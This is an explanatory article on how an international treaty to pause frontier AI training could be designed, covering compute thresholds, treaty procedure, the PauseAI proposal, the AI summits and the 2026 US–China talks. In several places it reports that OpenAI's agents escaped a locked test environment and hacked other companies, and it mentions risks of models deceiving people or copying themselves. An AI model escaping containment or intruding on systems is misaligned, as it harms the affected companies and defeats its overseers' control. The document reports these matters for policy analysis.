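# How an international treaty to pause frontier AI training could be designed and negotiated

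## What a pause treaty is and how treaties become binding

A pause treaty is a binding agreement between states to stop training artificial intelligence above a set limit until stated conditions hold. It would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most people who want such a treaty worry that frontier AI will lead to superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. No pause treaty exists, and the closest things to one are proposals from research groups and campaigners. World leaders have met about AI every year since 2023, but none of these summits has produced a binding commitment.

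### What the limit would apply to

A current AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. During training, computers feed the network a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks, such as programming, where software can score the result. A frontier training run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

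The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations. One operation is a FLOP, and for the text-prediction stage a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A good AI chip in 2023 performed roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so the training run would take about 700 years on one chip or 26 days on ten thousand.

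A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Lawmakers use these thresholds mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems early, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains. A developer can calculate how much compute a run will use before it starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities. A rival government can also check the figure against chip purchases and electricity use. The rule affects very few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can do frontier runs, and that each does one or two a year.

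The weakness of a compute threshold is that FLOP measure the amount of computation used in training, not how dangerous the resulting model is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it as a first filter to trigger closer scrutiny, never to settle a high-stakes decision directly. A treaty that bans every training run above a fixed threshold would go against that advice. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) follows it more closely, since runs above the threshold would be audited and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks looked unacceptable. But such a treaty would depend heavily on the institutes' judgement. Inspectors from rival states can agree on a count of operations much more easily than on whether a risk is acceptable, which is probably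 the best argument for a flat limit, even though it is crude.

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same FLOP, and developers have shifted a growing share of their computation from the text-prediction stage to later training and to letting a finished model work longer on each problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) responds to the objection, which it credits to Hooker, that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. It says the objection has some force but overlooks the limited role that thresholds can and should play. That defence works when a threshold is used as a filter, but it helps a pause treaty less because the threshold is the treaty's main rule.

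### The case for a pause and the case against

People who want a pause think that developers may soon build systems nobody can control, and that a mistake with superintelligence could be permanent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A month earlier Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It meant a verified suspension across laboratories in several countries at once, since (in Fudan University's summary) a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. Staff at the big AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary,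 though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Opponents argue that a pause would delay AI's benefits and help rivals. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg has argued that slowing American releases by even a month could erode US leadership, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an earlier essay, argues that a global pause is highly unlikely, so a national pause meant as a stop-gap might never become global and could be worse than nothing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* acknowledges that the serious proposal is narrow, a verified slowdown among the few actors who can build frontier systems, but doubts that governments still have the political capacity for it.

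Much of this is a case against one country stopping alone, and most treaty advocates accept it. Fortune (2026) reports that experts hold the same view about single companies. The remaining disagreement is over whether rivals could stop together and prove to each other that they had.

### From mandate to withdrawal

The rules for making treaties are much older than AI, and states wrote most of them down in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. According to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in an online treaty database, the convention dates from May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. (The United States signed it and never ratified it, though it accepts much of the content as customary law, the rules that bind states because states treat them as binding.)

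A treaty starts with a mandate. A body with enough standing, such as the UN General Assembly or a meeting of heads of government, decides to open talks, what they will cover and who may take part. It also decides how the group will make decisions, which can determine the outcome of the talks.

Diplomats then negotiate a text and adopt it, which fixes the wording. Under a consensus rule, the text passes only if no participating state objects, so every participant holds a veto. The Vienna Convention's default for an international conference is adoption by two-thirds of the states present and voting. Adoption does not bind any state to the treaty, and each state can decide whether to join regardless of how it voted.

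Signature commits a state only a little: until it ratifies, or makes clear that it won't, it must not do things that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The full commitment comes with ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound, usually after some domestic approval. For a treaty in the US constitutional sense that means two-thirds of the senators present. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. This stage can be slow even when nobody is fighting over it. Governments began signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding treaty on the subject, in September 2024. The European Parliament approved the EU's joining on 11 March 2026, a vote that the Council of Europe (2026) described as an important step in the EU's internal procedure. (That convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It puts no ceiling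 on anyone's training runs.)

Even then the treaty may not apply, because entry into force depends on a condition in the text, often a number of ratifications. The Council of Europe convention needs five, including at least three from the organisation's own members. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* therefore distinguishes a "contracting State", which has consented to be bound whether or not the treaty is in force, from a "party", for which the treaty is in force. A treaty creates no duties for a state that is not a party, called a "third State", without its consent. This rule matters most for a pause, because a hundred and ninety governments could ratify a ban on large training runs and the few that stayed out would be as free to train as before.

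Most treaties include a procedure for amendment. By default, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If the parties to a pause treaty lowered its compute threshold, some states could be bound by the new threshold and others by the old one, unless the original text set a different rule for amendments.

Arms-control treaties usually let a state withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. A large training run takes roughly three months, so if a pause treaty had the same clause, the remaining parties might have half a year between the notice and a new model, or less if the withdrawing state had secretly started training early.

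A political declaration skips most of these steps. Governments endorse a text without taking on legal duties, so they don't have to ratify it or wait for it to enter into force. A government that ignores its promise risks embarrassment but doesn't break the law. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves under international law, so a treaty can also be titled a protocol or a memorandum. Because declarations aren't binding, governments can agree on them quickly and many are willing to endorse them, as the US and China both did at the first AI summit in 2023, but a declaration can't hold a government to a pause.

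### The PauseAI proposal

PauseAI is an advocacy group that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. It asks governments for a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group stopped calling the pause "temporary" in September 2025, explaining to supporters that some readers took the word as a prediction that the pause would be short (PauseAI, 2025).

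The version of the proposal from October 2024 was simple about procedure: the summits should produce a treaty, and all UN member states should sign it (PauseAI (2024) offered no view on how to get them to). By 4 February 2025 the group had lost patience. The summits had produced nothing legally binding, and ordinary treaty-making struck it as slow and prone to vetoes. PauseAI (2025) therefore called for a new treaty-making process with four features:

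- The US and China both take part.
- No single country can veto the result.
- It is fast, because normal processes take years.
- All countries buy in.

The treaty would set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval for new training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example, and again before they deploy a model. The treaty would also ban training much more powerful general AI systems unless their safety could be guaranteed, and the ban would be permanent if that proved impossible. It would cover any general AI system that has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or seems likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects.

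For verification, PauseAI lists chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring of energy use and financial flows, and inspections of data centres, developers and chip factories. Its plan relies on the fact that very few companies make advanced AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-authored, bases its "Compute Pause Button" on restricting access to those chips. Independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities before deployment, though PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone. Because training gets cheaper every year, the group would also consider limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on improving hardware. Those limits would extend well beyond a handful of companies, to universities and the whole chip industry.

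Both numbers are too low. The upper line sits at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, which the 2024 version mentioned by name. Developers passed that level long ago, so the treaty would forbid new models of a kind that companies already sell, rather than freeze the frontier where it is. When PauseAI demonstrated in Brussels in February 2026, it demanded a pause on systems beyond the current state of the art, a far more lenient limit for which PauseAI (2026) set no figure. The example for the approval rule is a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, training it takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about three and a half days on a single 2023 chip, so the agency would spend its time reviewing student projects.

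### Where the four features collide

The demand that no single country be able to veto the treaty is hard to reconcile with the demand that the United States and China take part. Negotiators can stop any one state from blocking adoption by replacing consensus with a vote, but no majority can bind a state that does not consent to the treaty by ratifying it. If a pause is worthless unless both the United States and China join, either can veto it by refusing to ratify, whatever the rules of procedure.

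Neither the US nor China looks ready to give up its veto. Chatham House judges enforceable AI agreements politically untenable for both at present. In its assessment, the US sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot let outsiders access confidential model weights (the trained parameters) and training processes. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, describes a draft agreement that openly gives both countries a veto, since they initially form an executive council that acts only by unanimity.

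PauseAI has joined the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which aims, among other things, to prevent vetoes (PauseAI, *CBPAI*). *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, by the coalition's president, Guerreschi, proposes letting other states begin without the United States and China and build a joint AI laboratory worth more than $15 billion, with membership open to everyone at every stage. This gives smaller states a reason to join, but it is harder to see what it offers the United States or China, whose companies spend far more than that. It also would not stop American or Chinese training runs in the meantime.

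The coalition is named after the Baruch Plan, the failed US proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Guerreschi wants to learn from that failure. The plan failed partly because Bernard Baruch, who presented it, insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, whose participation was the plan's main purpose, refused.

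Speed and universal buy-in also conflict. The UN has 193 member states, each with its own ratification procedure, and any one of them could hold up a treaty that waits for them all. However, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system which shuts out large parts of the world will struggle with both verification and legitimacy. A treaty could start with a few states and stay open to the rest. The 2025 proposal's word, "buy-in", leaves room for this, though the 2024 demand for every signature did not. The quickest way to start this way is for Washington and Beijing to settle the text between themselves, but the other 191 governments would then be joining a treaty they had no part in writing.

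## The AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva

Since November 2023 governments have had regular opportunities to agree on limits for AI. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI summit that month at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met AI company chiefs at Évian in France, and about three weeks later the United Nations opened its own forum in Geneva. Each meeting ended in a political declaration or something weaker.

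| Meeting | Text | Who endorsed it | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | More than 50 countries and the EU | No | Yes |
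| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes |
| Évian, June 2026 | G7 leaders' declarations | The G7 | Yes | Not a member |
| Geneva, July 2026 | Co-chairs' summary | Nobody (the two chairs wrote it) | – | – |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park, including ministers, company leaders, academics and campaigners. On the first day the governments agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published and New Zealand joined a year later. The governments acknowledged that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and that part of the danger came from the difficulty of keeping such models under control. The summit's main achievement was getting both the United States and China to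 endorse that. The governments promised only to study the risks together, write national policies that might differ from one another, and meet again in 2024.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several tougher ideas that participants wanted to take up again at the summits in South Korea and France. Governments might turn voluntary commitments into law, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, and test models early in a training run. Together these would come close to a licensing system for frontier training. In the meantime, all the countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Some countries and the leading companies also agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release.

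The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced two texts. Leaders agreed to a short one, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the next day a larger group of ministers issued the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) reports that China attended but endorsed neither text. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part later.

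The ministers in Seoul came closer to a limit on frontier AI than any later summit has. They singled out models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

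*Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had asked participants to treat any model trained on 10^25 FLOP or more as high-risk and to forbid developers from releasing such models openly. It had also asked them to ban AI systems that make and carry out long-term plans until developers knew how to keep those systems under full control. The ministers adopted none of these proposals, and their statement contains no compute threshold.

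### Paris and New Delhi

France dropped "safety" from the title of its meeting, the AI Action Summit, which drew participants from more than 100 countries on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals mostly with access to AI, jobs, competition and the environment, and does not follow up on the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. China signed this time, as did India. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that the summit sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

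The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that the US "cannot and will not" accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The American delegation also objected to passages on the environment and on a role for the UN, according to *International AI Safety Summit Series* on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

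A year later, India's AI Impact Summit drew hundreds of thousands of people to New Delhi. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, considered it as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. The headline of Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also mentioned a "$200 billion boost". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the audience that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but the company chiefs spent most of their speeches on India's prospects. The companies made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to improve AI in neglected languages.

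On 20 February the White House official Michael Kratsios said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which it could do because the declaration required nothing of it. The text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", which appears more than fifteen times in the Bletchley Declaration. In it, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary initiatives. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba also endorsed the declaration, although China sent hardly anyone to the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 endorsing countries, and the official list later grew to 90.

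### Évian and the first UN Dialogue

At Évian, on 15–17 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies joined a working session with the G7 leaders. The leaders agreed to share data and to seek impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models, as Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports. Three days before the summit the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had switched them off worldwide. The other leaders took this mainly as a warning about depending on American technology. It also bears on a pause, because it showed that Washington can stop a frontier model abruptly when it wants to, with no treaty involved. (The order halted the use of two finished models, which is easier than halting training.)

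The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Participants signed nothing, but the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the points on which they saw "emerging convergence", including that AI holds promise for development and that poorer countries lack computing power and skills.

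A new UN scientific panel with 40 members presented its first report at the Dialogue. The panel estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. The panel's terms of reference also require its reports to be "non-prescriptive".

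While the UN held talks, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, were each gathering their own group of countries. In late June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, and in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues described the Chinese body as more about appearances than clear commitments.

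### Red lines and the calls of September 2026

Ressa had asked for much more a year earlier, when she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in New York in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, and over 70 organisations urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI, with robust enforcement. Their examples included putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human control. Such red lines are narrower than a pause, since developers could go on training larger models as long as the models did not cross them.

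By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, and with under four weeks left they will almost certainly miss the deadline.

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes new calls for controls on AI during the General Assembly's opening week in September 2026. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. On Monday, the UN panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been a victim of OpenAI's escaped agents that summer, briefed the Security Council. They asked for common testing standards and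 better disclosure of incidents.

The declaration by the 22 countries is the closest governments have come to the red lines, but it is another political declaration. Guterres made his appeal in a farewell address, so any follow-up will depend on his successor. Aguirre welcomed the week's speeches and asked each country to act domestically by licensing AI companies, making their executives criminally liable and halting AI systems that improve themselves.

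### The next meetings and what they may negotiate

The next UN Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027. Switzerland then hosts the next summit of the Bletchley series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government has set a budget of about six million francs, appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run the summit, and chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) lists the summit's two priorities: AI as a driver of innovation and welfare, and the reliable and responsible development and use of AI. These plans do not include treaty negotiations.

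The UN Dialogue has no such mandate either. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the panel and the Dialogue defines the Dialogue as a platform "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", for up to two days a year. Its most ambitious task is for the co-chairs of the 2027 session to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" for use in a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text of 2024. The Assembly has not yet authorised any session after that one.

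UN members considered giving the Dialogue more to do. The draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated that June provided for two diplomats to lead consultations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. The resolution would have been non-binding, but members still dropped the plan, and in August the General Assembly adopted the weaker text without a vote. That text also excludes military AI, as do the summit declarations. A forum with that restriction could not negotiate a full pause treaty, because any state could continue a banned training run in a defence laboratory.

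### How far the companies kept their promises

The summits' most specific promises came from companies. At Seoul, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the commitments recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit that would set thresholds of intolerable risk, explain how the company would stay below them, and commit it "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not. That last promise is a conditional pause, and no summit has produced anything closer to a pause. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged its own compliance, and was free to rewrite its framework.

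Most of the sixteen had not fully kept their promise by the deadline, according to The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve published policies. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one, including all three Chinese companies, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found. But several companies published late, and more than half of the frameworks counted in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) date from 2025, the year of the deadline.

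Companies have been better at publishing frameworks than at keeping the promise to stop. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade, which was only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. The institute has a cause to promote and chose several reviewers who share its worries, which makes the grades somewhat less reliable. The finding about the pledges is easier to trust because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's published policy.

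This is roughly what treaty advocates would have predicted, since a promise to stop even if others continue gets harder to keep as the threshold gets nearer.

### The case for the summits

Defenders of the summits can point to new institutions. Britain launched the first government AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and within six months the United States, Japan and Singapore had their own. At Seoul, governments agreed to link the institutes in a network, as the UK government announced. A pause treaty that depended on judging models as well as counting FLOP would need people who can test models, and the institutes employ them. But the institutes mostly work by agreement with the companies. The American institute signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

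Bengio's scientific report has probably had more influence. An interim version appeared at Seoul, and the report has since become a series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in the month of the Delhi summit. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion saw governments' views of AI risk converging, partly because of this report and the UN panel's. They noted that the report's risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the report. If American and Chinese negotiators ever discuss a pause, they will have some shared vocabulary.

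The more general defence is that binding agreements often start as non-binding ones. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of principles, and states turned most of it into two treaties in 1966, which entered into force ten years later. Something similar has already happened with the Seoul commitments in the United States, where California law now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

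But 28 years is too long to wait for a treaty for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Non-binding texts also lead to binding ones when governments make them more specific over time, and the AI declarations have become vaguer. In Seoul, ministers planned to define dangerous capabilities. Two summits later, in New Delhi, governments recognised "the potential security aspects". The Seoul text would therefore be a better starting point for a treaty than the New Delhi one.

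### Why nothing binding came out

Conditions for an agreement were better in May 2024 than they have been since. Safety was still at the top of the agenda, the US administration at the time was willing to sign, and 27 governments had agreed on a list of severe risks. Yet they went no further than stating an "ambition" to develop proposals. The two most common explanations, American opposition and the drift towards investment, therefore cannot explain why the first two summits did not achieve more.

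Those two summits, like every other meeting in the series, had no mandate to negotiate and no draft treaty. But this explains little, because governments write their own mandates. They could have opened treaty talks at Bletchley, where participants were already discussing legally binding rules, but chose to leave the subject for later. The UN's retreat from its June 2025 draft is better evidence that governments chose weak mandates, because there they were offered a somewhat stronger one and took the weaker.

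The way officials prepare summit declarations adds to the problem, because a text that dozens of governments must be able to accept within days cannot require much of them. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had the Paris text three days before the summit opened, and that it was already described as the statement "to be adopted" there. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from nine days before the Delhi meeting, matches almost word for word the text that 90 countries endorsed. Diplomats also settle treaties before the signing ceremony, but over months or years, with lawyers and with something at stake.

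The change of agenda is well documented, did real damage, and explains why the Seoul plan for thresholds disappeared. It was also partly a response to what most governments wanted. Before the UN Dialogue, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The disagreement about risk is therefore mainly about priority. At Bletchley, 28 countries accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but for a government with few chips and AI engineers, being left behind is the more immediate worry.

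Since 2025 American opposition has been the largest obstacle. Vance in Paris, Kratsios in New Delhi and Trump in New York all publicly rejected international control, and no pause could work without the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power. China's record is harder to interpret. It endorsed three of the four summit declarations but not the Seoul texts, which were the most specific about dangerous capabilities. Signing the others did not require it to give anything up, so its signatures are weak evidence that it would accept a limit.

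Verification, the means by which parties check on one another, may well be the hardest problem for a real treaty, but the summits provide no evidence on whether it is. Participants at Bletchley discussed government testing of companies' models. None of the declarations covers how one government could inspect another's training runs, because the talks never produced a rule that would require such inspections.

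Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave Perrigo another explanation. Companies build almost all frontier AI in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so other governments have little leverage to force a global conversation, and the two countries don't need them to take part. If Leicht is right, a larger or better-run summit would not have helped much, and a binding limit was more likely to begin with the 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping.

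## The US–China meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They agreed that their governments would talk about AI and warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit anyone's training runs.

### Why a pause needs both countries

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, and the UN panel estimates that the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average. Researchers at MIRI estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months. By then Chinese developers would have caught up, and nothing would oblige them to stop. A pause by China alone would gain almost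 nothing, because American companies are ahead and would reach each new level at about the same time anyway.

These figures are rough. They cover only released models, not those that companies keep private, and the lag could change once one side stopped. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and papers, and would probably slow down without them. But the Chinese government might see an American pause as a chance to overtake. Either way, a pause by one country would probably last months rather than years.

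Chips are the other reason. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest features. The US government uses export rules to decide who may buy the chips, and those rules also apply to foreign companies that rely on American technology. China's own AI chips are at least one generation behind, according to *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from American Compass, an advocacy group that wants to end all sales of advanced chips to China.

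A large number of older chips can make up for some of that. In December 2025 Trump decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, called exporting American hardware "possibly decisive in the AI race" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which many of the largest AI supercomputers still use, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. But none had shipped by mid-September, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build up its own chip industry.

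A treaty could use the chip supply to hold back third countries only if the United States took part. It would also need China, which is trying to build its own supply chain and could sell chips to anyone the treaty shut out.

The United States and China also each gathered a rival group of partner governments in the summer of 2026. If either country opposed a pause treaty, many of its partners would probably stay out too.

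An agreement between the two alone would last longer than a pause by one of them, but it would also run out. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, which is in line with some published estimates. A country with a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous model needs today would have enough after about two years, and a country with a hundredth after about four, without buying a single chip. It might take longer in practice, since American and Chinese laboratories do much of the research that improves algorithms, and a pause could slow that research down. But engineers and investors could move to wherever training was still legal. The two countries would have to use the time to bring other states in or to keep chips away from them. (The MIRI draft, with its two-country council, starts from the same idea.)

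A US–China pact would also have to cover each country's companies when they operate abroad. Chinese firms can rent computing power in overseas data centres, so a pact that applied only on American and Chinese soil would leave a large gap.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Bessent named two risks for Trump and Xi to discuss in Beijing, weaponised AI and runaway AI, according to *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column in Townhall. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that the two leaders agreed at their mid-May meeting to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to Stan's headline. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by the Stanford-run forum DigiChina, specialists saw only an "uncertain promise"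 in the new channels for consultation.

The two governments then took four months to hold a first session. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned session as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Officials had met once under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the session took place in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. Including AI in a trade negotiation could help with a bargain, because the same officials deal with tariffs and can offer something in return for restraint on AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could also end the AI talks.

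Some people hoped the session would cover the speed of AI development. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, thought nobody should expect a treaty from it but wanted the two sides to begin discussing how to moderate the pace. A few days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the governments published AI results that did not mention pace.

The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet released late on the last night of the visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the version from China's State Council, and their wording is almost identical. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange would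 come "by November" in the White House's text and "in November" in China's.

The only other difference is the name, which is "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the White House text and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the term, but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence". The American name could easily mislead people who want a treaty on superintelligence, because the dialogue covers AI in general and neither text singles out systems more capable than humans.

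The agreement sets no limit on AI and gives nobody a mandate to negotiate one. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. It isn't clear, for example, whether Washington would have had to call Beijing about OpenAI's escaped agents in July. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026) summarises the Chinese list of outcomes, which includes AI along with tariffs, drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo.

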